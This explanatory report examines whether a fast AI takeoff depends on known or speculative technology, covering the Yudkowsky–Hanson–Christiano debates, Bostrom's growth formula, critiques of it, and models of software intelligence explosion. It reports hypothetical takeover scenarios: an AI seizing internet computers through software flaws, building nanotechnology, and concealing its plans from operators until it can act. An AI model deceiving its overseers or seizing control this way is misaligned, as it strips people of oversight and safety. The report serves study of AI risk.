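# Fast AI takeoff (FOOM): does it depend on known technology or on speculative capabilities?

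## What a fast takeoff is and what it could depend on

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months. A fast takeoff is also called a hard takeoff or FOOM, a term best known from a debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. People who take the hypothesis seriously worry that such a system could act before anyone understood it well enough to stop it. A common objection is that the hypothesis depends entirely on imaginary technology. This may be true of only some parts of the hypothesis, so the parts need to be separated first.

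"Fast takeoff" has no agreed definition. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on an online forum, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft takeoff as one that takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses three categories in his book *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts, a research group, summarizes as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A three-month takeoff would therefore be hard under LessWrong's definition but only moderate under Bostrom's.

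The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead. In a slow takeoff, by his definition, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the current rate, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Takeoff speed measured this way can also differ from speed measured in elapsed time, because a laboratory could hold a vastly superhuman system for a month without world output changing.

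Speed also differs from continuity. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats a takeoff as continuous if ability follows a curve that observers could have extrapolated, and as discontinuous if it suddenly departs from that curve. A takeoff can therefore be very fast but smooth and predictable, or slow with sudden jumps.

### Takeoff, explosion and self-improvement

A takeoff is an outcome, and an intelligence explosion is one possible cause of it. An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in AI ability that happens because better AI systems build better AI systems, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of AI to improve AI, whether or not it leads to runaway growth. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) links these terms in a chain, in which self-improvement is the mechanism, the explosion is the process,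 and the "singularity", an older and looser word, is the end state. This chain fits the classic scenario but not every scenario, because self-improvement can happen without an explosion and a fast takeoff can happen without self-improvement.

The term "self-improvement" is a little misleading because it covers more than an AI improving itself. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing nearly all the research with some help from AI to AI doing all of it, and he includes an AI that builds an entirely new system without changing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the same view that the improvement loop can consist of people, AI agents, automated tests and data centers together. The loop is recursive because the gains from one round add to the capacity for making the next. An AI that finds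 a cheaper way to train AI systems might add to that capacity, whereas one that writes a company's billing software does not. The paper also warns that AI's growing share of AI research does not by itself show that the loop sustains itself.

Self-improvement can continue indefinitely and still add little ability. Suppose an AI system scores 100 on some scale of ability and builds a successor that scores 150. If the easy improvements are then gone and each later round yields half the gain of the one before, the scores run 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Every system builds a better one, but none reaches 200. Now suppose instead that each system doubles the ability of the last but takes two years to do it. Ten rounds multiply ability about a thousandfold, which most people would call an explosion, but they take twenty years. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on both the gain per round and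 the time each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, argued that a process that feeds on its own results should either peter out or go FOOM. He thought a gentle rise unlikely because it would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. By contrast, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, allow for an explosion, an early fizzle or anything in between, and note that there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, decline to set a speed threshold for the word "explosion". They would use it even if AI replaced human researchers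 and made progress much faster, but the new pace then held steady.

A fast takeoff without self-improvement needs some other source of sudden gain. One candidate is a hardware overhang, in which there are enough computers to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. Once the software exists, many such systems can run at once. Yudkowsky described a related case, in which a slowly improving AI spreads onto thousands of times as much hardware within minutes. He conceded that this step "isn't particularly recursive of itself", although it could speed up any self-improvement that followed. Human engineers might also produce a very large leap in capability. Davidson and colleagues put the time needed to train a new leading model at about three months. If one such training run carried a system from human level to far above it, the takeoff would be fast even though no AI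 had contributed to the improvement. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky has come to think that leaps of this sort may arrive before self-improvement matters.

The length of a takeoff also depends on how one defines its start and end. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Genewein and colleagues start from the median person's level on most cognitive tasks and end with a stricter definition of superintelligence. Their superintelligence reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human but does nothing else, meets neither definition. A takeoff that ends when AI beats the best individual in each field is much shorter than one that ends when it beats whole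 fields of research, and some disagreements about speed are partly disagreements about which endpoint people mean.

### Three steps

The fast takeoff scenario contains three claims, and an argument for one gives little support to the others. The first is that AI improves AI quickly. The second is that the improved AI becomes better than people across many fields, not only at improving AI. The third is that it turns this ability into physical or political power. LessWrong's definition of takeoff combines the last two, since it requires a system that is both superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization.

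The first step takes place mostly inside computers at first. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to speed up its own development, which are better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. The delays get longer in that order. Training a model takes about three months, fitting a new chip technology into existing factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. So if software gains alone prove too weak, even this step depends on physical manufacturing.

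An AI could succeed at the first step and still fail at the second. It might design superb training algorithms, a task where feedback is quick, cheap and automatic, but remain mediocre at epidemiology or diplomacy, where feedback is slow or ambiguous. The third step has further obstacles. Genewein and colleagues argue that superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. It could not send signals faster than light, it would have to wait for any experiment that no simulation can replace, and it would need time and energy to build things. They add that such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible. For example, knowing that physical processes take time is not enough to work out how many months it must take to develop a vaccine.

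The steps need not come in order. An AI that acquired money or factories early could use them to get more compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems and carry out AI experiments, and then return to the first step with more resources. A system stuck at the second step might also be dangerous if its few superhuman skills happened to be the ones that bring power. Still, the question of what technology the scenario needs has to be answered separately for each step.

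### Four grades of technology

The word "speculative" is too broad, since it can describe both a factory that no one has yet paid for and a machine that would break the laws of thermodynamics. This report sorts such claims into its own four grades, explained below with elevators as examples. The grades are not an established classification in the literature.

| Grade | What belongs in it | Example |
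|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing technology | Tools that are in use today | The elevator in an office building |
| 2. Extended engineering | Things that people could build from known science with more effort, scale or skill | An elevator for a tower somewhat taller than any now standing |
| 3. Permitted but unbuilt technology | Machines that known physics appears to allow but that nobody has made or knows how to make | An elevator that climbs a cable from the ground into orbit |
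| 4. New physics | Effects that would require laws of nature not yet known | An elevator that rises because its motor switches off gravity |

Grade 3 differs from grade 2 in that nobody knows how to do the thing, and from grade 4 in that known laws allow it. The grades don't measure cost or likelihood, so a grade 2 project can be extremely expensive, and a grade 3 machine may need only one more good idea. The grades are as of December 2026.

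Some claims are hard to grade because they involve building existing technology much faster than usual. A chip factory is grade 1. If one normally takes three years to build, a thousandfold speedup would finish it in a little over a day. No known construction method comes close to that pace, since concrete has to harden and crews have to install and adjust delicate equipment. The grade therefore has to apply to the whole claim, including the speed. Cutting three years to two by hiring more crews is grade 2, while building the factory in a day is grade 3 at best. Building a thousand factories side by side at normal speed may be only grade 2 and would give a thousand times the output, but the first chip would still arrive after three years, too late to contribute to a takeoff that happens within weeks.

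The opposite difficulty comes from machines that exist in nature but that nobody can design. A yeast cell takes in sugar and copies itself within a few hours. No engineer could design one from raw chemicals, but bakers have used yeast for millennia, so using it is grade 1. Altering its genes so that it makes a new product is often grade 2, and designing a wholly new kind of self-copying cell is grade 3. Living cells prove that self-copying machinery breaks no law of physics, which rules out grade 4, but only for similar machinery in similar conditions. Yeast thriving in warm sugar water is no evidence that something similar could thrive on dry rock. Likewise, brains show that matter can think as well as people do, but not how much better it can think.

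A scenario with several stages gets the same grade as the most speculative stage it requires. A speculative stage isn't required if an easier one would achieve the same result. For example, an AI in a story might get more compute by converting a mountain into a computer, but if it could rent enough servers instead, the scenario doesn't depend on converting the mountain.

### Speculative minds and speculative tools

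A plan can use only existing tools and still assume an agent that does not exist. In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, an AI reads the machine code of operating systems and network equipment, finds the flaws, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. The tools all existed at the time, but the AI was speculative because it had to be able to find and exploit those flaws unaided and to be improving itself already.

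In another example, from LessWrong's entry on the intelligence explosion, both the mind and the tools are speculative. An AI gains access to other computers over the internet and uses them to invent molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines of molecular size that build products with atomic precision). It orders the first devices from an online manufacturing service and uses them to turn bedrock into a supercomputer. The internet is grade 1 and the molecular machines are grade 3. An objection to the nanotechnology alone does not apply to Yudkowsky's version. Both versions also make assumptions about the agent that the internet's existence does not support.

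The same grades apply to minds. A model now on sale is grade 1, a larger one trained by the same methods is grade 2, and a system that would have to learn in a way nobody has yet worked out is grade 3. Speculation about minds and speculation about tools are not fully independent, since a better mind may invent better tools. But the claim that "a superintelligence would find a way" relies entirely on the mind's assumed abilities, and the tool still has not been built.

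How speculative the agent is depends on what AI systems can already do. Developers first train a large neural network, a program whose behavior comes from billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text and other data. They then refine it for particular tasks with further training. The finished model can use extra compute to reason at length before it answers, and surrounding software lets it operate other programs as an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits a growing part of recent progress to techniques applied after the initial training.

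By December 2026 such systems do work that very few people could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in prerelease tests the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues list cases in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and in which an autonomous search found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted repairs for them. That last skill is a large part of what Yudkowsky had to imagine in 2008. Genewein and colleagues judge today's models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be human-level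 AI by their definition, with clear weaknesses in robust planning, very long tasks and learning from experience after training.

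## The original argument and the objections to its premises

Good (1959) described the intelligence explosion in a technical report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, six years before the article that made the idea famous. He wrote that people could put a sufficiently good machine to work on designing a better one, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

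The 1965 version takes only two sentences, which the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), quotes before disputing them. Spelled out as premises, with the additions that the full scenario needs, the argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
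3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each new machine is a better designer than its predecessor, and the gains do not dwindle from round to round.
5. The rounds are short enough for the whole rise to take days or months.
6. The gains stay inside one project, which outruns everyone else.

Good stated only the first three premises and concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too much from one round of improvement to the next, and a fast takeoff requires that the rounds be short. For a single AI to overpower the world, one project must also keep its lead.

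The machine could plausibly design something better than itself. People working near the limit of their ability would have built it, and a designer well beyond human ability should be able to improve on their work. But the improvement might be small, as in the earlier example of an AI whose gains halve each round.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, although he notes that some philosophers doubt this or doubt that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea. Good's first premise is stronger than the argument needs. A machine that designed AI better than anyone could start the loop even if it lacked other ordinary human abilities. But this weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion, that the loop would produce better and better AI designers. The claim that they would also be superior in other fields would need separate support.

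Designing an AI also takes more than reasoning. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (Fodor, 2018) argues that an advanced AI would have many specialized subsystems, and that getting them to work together takes experiment and tinkering. However good the design, an AI designer has to wait for test results.

### Intelligence applied to itself

Yudkowsky's version relies less on comparisons with human intellect. He developed it in a 2008 debate with Hanson, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky treats intelligence as optimization power, the ability to steer events toward outcomes that fit a goal and that chance would almost never produce. Nearly every random arrangement of steel and cable would collapse, so a standing bridge is a sign of a strong optimizer. The definition also covers evolution, which produces structures that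 chance alone would not.

Evolution built human brains, and those brains build tools, but the tools have so far done little to redesign the brains. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over what happens once that changes. Yudkowsky pointed out that people have no access to their own source code and cannot copy themselves to test changes. An AI might be able to do both, and each improvement would then help it make the next one. It could also grow by adding hardware. He imagined a working AI mind that becomes a hundred times larger and runs some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast, which would give it more brainpower than its designers had used to build it.

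Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts another of Yudkowsky's examples. Computer chips once doubled in density about every 18 months. In about 21 hours, a mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience as many years as passed between Socrates's birth and Alan Turing's death, so Yudkowsky asked why it should still need 18 months to produce the next chips. Dividing 18 months by a million gives less than a minute, but Alexander adds that other inputs would limit the pace long before it got that fast. The example shows that a trend set by human researchers need not continue at the same pace once they no longer do the work, but it gives no estimate of the new pace.

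Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can have enormous effects is the human species. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10 percent of human impact. Natural selection shaped early humans for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and people with much the same brains later built nuclear plants.

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so it could leave a large and easy improvement in those abilities unused for millions of years. Companies that sell AI look for such improvements and should find them early and in smaller pieces. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years before it remembers to open a sales department. Yudkowsky accepts that deliberate optimization may change the course of development but maintains that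 the human case is evidence about which designs are possible.

The comparison is better evidence that small changes can produce broad gains than it is of when AI developers will find those changes. Humans built nuclear plants by accumulating knowledge over thousands of years while their brains stayed much the same, so the comparison is also not an example of brains redesigning brains.

### What would make the rate jump

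In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom condensed the argument into a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the design effort that goes into the AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the AI's resistance to improvement, measured as the effort needed to add one point of intelligence. If a team supplies 100 units of effort a month and each point takes 20, the AI gains five points a month. The rate rises if the team supplies more effort or each point takes less, and it rises most if both happen. Bostrom expected effort to rise as a promising project attracted people and money, and then to rise much further as the AI took over the work.

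| Design effort | Cost of each further unit | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | The same number of points each month |
| Rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence | Constant | Exponential, with a fixed doubling time |
| Rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence | Falls in proportion as intelligence rises | Hyperbolic, with each doubling taking half as long as the last |

Bostrom's worked example uses the last kind of growth and adds a constant outside effort, *c*. If the AI's own effort equals its intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance equals 1/*I*, intelligence grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The example starts when the AI contributes as much as the outsiders do, and assumes that intelligence was doubling every 18 months before the AI began to contribute. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at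 18 months. Intelligence can't actually become infinite, so the formula must fail before then, but it could hold long enough for an AI to far exceed human level.

### Whether the gains hold up

The explosive result depends on recalcitrance falling as intelligence rises. Bostrom based this assumption on the history of computing, in which capacity had doubled about every 18 months with what he supposed was roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. Economists have found that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry needed far more labor and money to keep chips improving at the same pace.

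This correction weakens the formula less than it first appears to. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-millionfold over the same period. By the end, a doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start, but each additional transistor took far less. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of improvement, so if intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, recalcitrance did fall steeply.

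Thorstad's more damaging objection is that intelligence does not grow in proportion to transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

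How fast progress appears also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's expected score relative to the opponent's by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the same history can look like slow or explosive growth. The argument requires a measure of how much each gain in intelligence helps with designing the next AI.

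In *The Singularity*, a 2010 restatement of Good's argument, Chalmers proposed that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad finds the support for this thin. Chalmers argued that Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. This is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also treats two abilities as one, since people more intelligent than Turing in other ways could not have designed a computer.

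Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that the problems themselves get harder, so AI researchers would face the same difficulty. That seems right, but research can still produce more each year if the number of researchers grows fast enough, which is how chips kept improving for decades. Whether AI could add researchers faster than the research gets harder depends on quantities that have to be measured, and neither Good's argument nor the drug figures provide them.

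More broadly, Thorstad argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion, because sustained growth across many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and they have not given extraordinary evidence for it. Rapid growth often stops. In 1960, a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad does not say that an explosion is physically impossible, and he allows that diminishing returns may not prevent a short advance beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but considers a rapid rise with consequences for safety credible. A critic can therefore reject Bostrom's figures and still expect self-improvement to matter.

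### Whether the speed is an assumption

Fodor accuses Bostrom of assuming the speed he sets out to prove. One of Bostrom's arguments involves an AI with two subsystems, one of which improves quickly but contributes nothing until it passes a threshold. An outsider would see slow progress and then a sudden acceleration. Fodor replies that the acceleration takes days only if the hidden subsystem was already improving that quickly, and that Bostrom gives no reason to think so. The mechanism explains why the pace might change without warning, but not how fast the new pace would be.

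The charge of circularity works less well against another of Bostrom's arguments, that the gap between a dull person and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible minds. Fodor says that we can't infer from a short distance how long it will take to cross. But if AI took ten years to get from the level of a mouse to that of the dullest human, and the distance from there to Einstein was a hundredth as great, AI progressing at the same pace would reach Einstein's level in about five weeks. A commenter on Fodor's essay made the same general point. This calculation isn't circular, but it needs an independent measure of the distance and covers progress only up to Einstein's level.

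Bostrom also suggested that a new AI could become more capable quickly by reading everything or by moving to more hardware. Fodor replies that fast reading matters little, because the pace depends on how long it takes to develop each more capable version of the AI. He also thinks a promising AI would already be running on nearly as much hardware as its developers could provide. But even a developer who has used every available chip to train a model can afterwards use the same chips to run many copies of it, so some spare capacity can still appear.

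Fodor also argues that human researchers set the pace until AI matches people, and that human research doesn't go from clearly subhuman to superhuman systems in days. Training runs can look like exceptions, because a single model may go from useless to excellent within days. Another commenter under Fodor's essay quoted Christiano's answer that this hardly bears on takeoff speed, because a finished model should be compared with the previous finished model, not with its own half-trained state.

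### Whether a long approach comes first

Christiano accepts that AI that improves AI will lead to runaway growth. But he argues that AI mediocre at improving AI will come before AI great at it, and will already speed up research. He measures this by the output of the whole field, including all its delays. When AI first matches people's contribution, he expects it to take about a year to double its impact, rather than weeks.

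After that, the doublings could come faster. In Christiano's illustration, AI first doubles the speed of research, then doubles it again after six months and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings together would take less than a year. His "slow" takeoff could therefore finish within months, which others would call fast. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether years of visible upheaval come first. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

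Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases an average of 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies out. If each releases 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over ten thousand generations. A tiny difference in design separates the two outcomes, so mediocre self-improvement might precede great self-improvement by only a month. Alexander doubts the analogy because an AI doesn't lose ability between improvements the way a reactor loses neutrons.

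By the same arithmetic, a reaction can cross the threshold and still grow slowly. If each generation is 1.001 times the size of the last, the reaction needs about 700 generations to double. A nuclear pile gets through them quickly, but if each generation were a three-month training run, one doubling would take more than 170 years.

Yudkowsky's better reply to the expectation of visible upheaval is that smooth progress in AI ability can have abrupt effects, because some effects occur only once ability passes a threshold. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its plans from its operators would have reason to wait, and might act once it could hide all of them. Regulation could also keep useful AI out of the economy for years. World output would then stay on trend until a system could ignore regulators, making output a poor warning sign even if ability had grown steadily.

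Events since 2021 fit Christiano's view that AI would improve gradually before any threshold fairly well. That year he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether OpenAI's coding assistant Codex was useful at all, and Christiano predicted a series of gradually better assistants. Five years later AI does programming work on the scale that Genewein and colleagues describe, and many useful products came out in between. Yudkowsky did better on the one bet they agreed on. He gave AI a higher chance of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July of that year. We can't tell from either result whether there is a threshold further on.

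### One project against the world

Hanson's objection is about where the growth happens. In the 2008 debate, he imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that help improve one another, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and early forms of hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted tools that would help his team make better tools, and he foresaw much of modern computing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

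Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better mouse makes an engineer's work easier but leaves the engineer's brain as it was, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes the designer. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would build on their own gains any more strongly than human teams with good tools do.

Hanson raised the same problem with Bostrom's book in 2014. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which relies on its own well-tuned parts. A small project would have to improve thousands of such parts faster than the rest of the world combined. If better software makes it easier to write software, rivals benefit too. Secrecy would protect the project's lead but cost it the revenue it needs to grow.

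Modern language models provide evidence for both sides. A single training method has produced ability in many fields without anyone writing a separate part for each, which is not how Hanson expected progress to happen. But the models learn from text written by millions of people, which fits his view that useful content comes from the whole economy. Christiano adds that sudden leads are most likely where little money has been invested, as when a large laboratory took up the game of Go. He expects them to be much rarer in an industry that has invested trillions of dollars.

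Even if Hanson is right, AI as a whole could still improve very quickly. A widely shared intelligence explosion might transform the world within months without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. His objection therefore weakens the case for one AI taking over much more than the case for rapid self-improvement.

### Which premises concern technology

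The premise that one project can keep its lead is largely about economics, and the premise that design is intellectual work is about what designers do. The premises about technology are that people can build an ultraintelligent machine, that better designs remain to be found, and that each round of improvement is short. None of these refers to a particular device, and Good did not specify what the machine would be made of or which improvement it would make first.

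The argument has survived several changes of technology because it is this general. Good wrote before the microprocessor existed, and his reasoning applies unchanged to neural networks. A critic who shows that one proposed improvement cannot work has ruled out only one path to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky defends his own scenarios in a similar way. He offers them as examples and complains when readers treat a flaw in one as a refutation of his whole view.

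But we can't tell what building a better design would take just from knowing that one exists. The next improvement might be a more efficient program for existing chips (grade 2) or a way of learning that nobody has yet worked out (grade 3). The argument is compatible with either, and with a sequence in which easy software changes come first and further progress has to wait for new factories.

Another limit of Good's argument is that it supports only the existence of a superintelligent agent. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) divides the path from superintelligence to rapid catastrophe into six conditions. The agent must exist, have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and turn that knowledge into control over the world before its misuse of that control can become a catastrophe.

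The case for self-improvement is stronger for being general, since almost any improvement that is large and quick enough would do. But generality leaves a gap in the case for physical power, because an AI needs particular tools that work and are ready in time.

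## Whether AI research can run away on existing computers

The self-improvement loop needs no new chips if better software alone can drive it. Software here means everything in an AI system except the chips, including its network design, training method, data and the programs that let it use tools. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines a scenario in which AI systems take over all AI research and quickly make one another more capable without any additional chips.

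This scenario uses existing computers (grade 1), but it also requires AI that can do all of AI research. No such AI exists, although AI already does a large part of the research. If it did exist, each gain in efficiency would let the same computers run more AI researchers to look for further gains. The dispute over diminishing returns left open whether the number of these researchers would grow faster than the research gets harder. A short equation shows what the answer depends on.

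### The growth equation

Ord starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labor. In Jones's model, with k as a constant,

rate of increase of A = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for the effort lost when researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers get only twice as much done. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage improvement that the same researchers achieve per month.

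While people do the research, L grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does it, the amount of labor equals the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Replacing L with C × A gives

rate of increase of A = k × C^λ × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

With C fixed, p determines whether doublings of efficiency speed up or slow down. If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling is faster than the one before, and if p is below 1, each is slower. Since p exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β, growth runs away when the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

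This ratio, r, is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort doubles efficiency twice, so the same computers can run four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort lets them run only about 1.4 times as many, too few to double the cumulative effort again in the same time. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, and how sharply it does so depends on p. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.2, r is still 2 but p is 1.2.

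Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The time needed for ten doublings, which multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, is then:

| Value of p | Later doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Each takes 7 percent longer than the last | About 84 months |
| 1 | Each takes six months | 60 months |
| 1.1 | Each takes 7 percent less time than the last | About 45 months |
| 1.5 | Each takes 29 percent less time than the last | About 20 months |
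| 1.5, but no doubling can take less than three months | The second takes just over four months and the rest take three | About 34 months |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000, would be slightly more progress than the field made in those seven years.

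In the fourth row, the tenth doubling takes about eight days and infinitely many more would follow within the next three weeks, so this equation, like Bostrom's formula, must fail before those weeks are over. The modest speed limit in the last row adds more than a year.

Even the quickest of these cases lasts 20 months, so none is a fast takeoff. That would require much faster research from the start. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore treats the initial speed-up from automation separately from the returns that follow. Eth and Davidson expect that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. If that made research ten times as fast, the first doubling would take 18 days instead of six months, and the times in the first four rows of the table would be a tenth as long. Even at p = 0.9,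 where the gains dwindle, ten doublings would take only about eight months. The last row would barely change, because each doubling there takes at least three months, and ten take at least 30.

So a takeoff can be fast even when r is below 1, if the initial speed-up is large enough. But a tenfold speed-up is hard to achieve. If λ is 0.5, it takes a hundred times as many researchers, all with enough compute to test their ideas.

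The equation also leaves out intelligence. A measures efficiency, so Ord calls the result a labor explosion, in which the same computers run more and more AI workers of the same ability. He regards it as a lower bound because AI researchers could also try to make their successors smarter. Whether these gains would carry over to other fields is a separate question.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, test it and build it into a new system before it can help. Ord shows that this delay, called the generation time, changes what kind of growth is possible.

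If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, and four finite gains in efficiency can't produce an infinite one, however large each is. Growth can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the rounds must shrink toward zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AIs work on making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed doubles the AIs' own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the infinite series ends after four years. If the rounds instead last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so growth remains finite at every date.

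Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the programs around itself in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving how developers train the model takes months. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

Takeoff could still be fast without infinite growth. If every round takes three months and successive rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the AI is more than 30,000 times as efficient after a year. This growth is faster than any exponential but has no vertical asymptote, a date at which efficiency would become infinite. Ord finds that such growth occurs in only a small share of the cases covered by the smooth equation, but becomes the normal form of runaway growth once each round takes a minimum time.

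The example also shows why he insists on distinguishing generation time from doubling time. The generation time stays at three months, while the time per doubling falls from three months to about 11 days. The table's three-month limit on doublings is therefore a stricter assumption than a three-month training run, because it also requires that no round more than doubles efficiency.

Ord's own sketch of an explosion is less extreme. In his sketch, each round improves efficiency by a fixed proportion. Growth speeds up while AI is shortening the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as the improvements run out. During the early phase, an observer might see monthly growth rise from 10 to 20 to 30 percent. Even if that pattern continued, the curve would have no vertical asymptote, though it would look as if it were heading for one.

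Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from the same delay. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. The number is above 1 if a small improvement in AI leads to more than enough extra research to offset the growing difficulty. The improvement's effects then multiply, but only as fast as new systems appear. With a reproduction number of 2, the extra progress can at best double once per development cycle, however much research happens in the meantime. With 1.5, doubling takes at least about 1.7 cycles, or about five months if a cycle takes three months.

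Developers could try to shorten the cycle. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, so later training runs could get progressively quicker. But efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also be used to train a more capable model.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. In the measurements they collected, the compute needed to train image recognition systems to a given performance halved about every 16 months. For language models, it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The cost of running a language model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins got thinner. They settled on six months for language models and concluded that software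 efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1 in their model.

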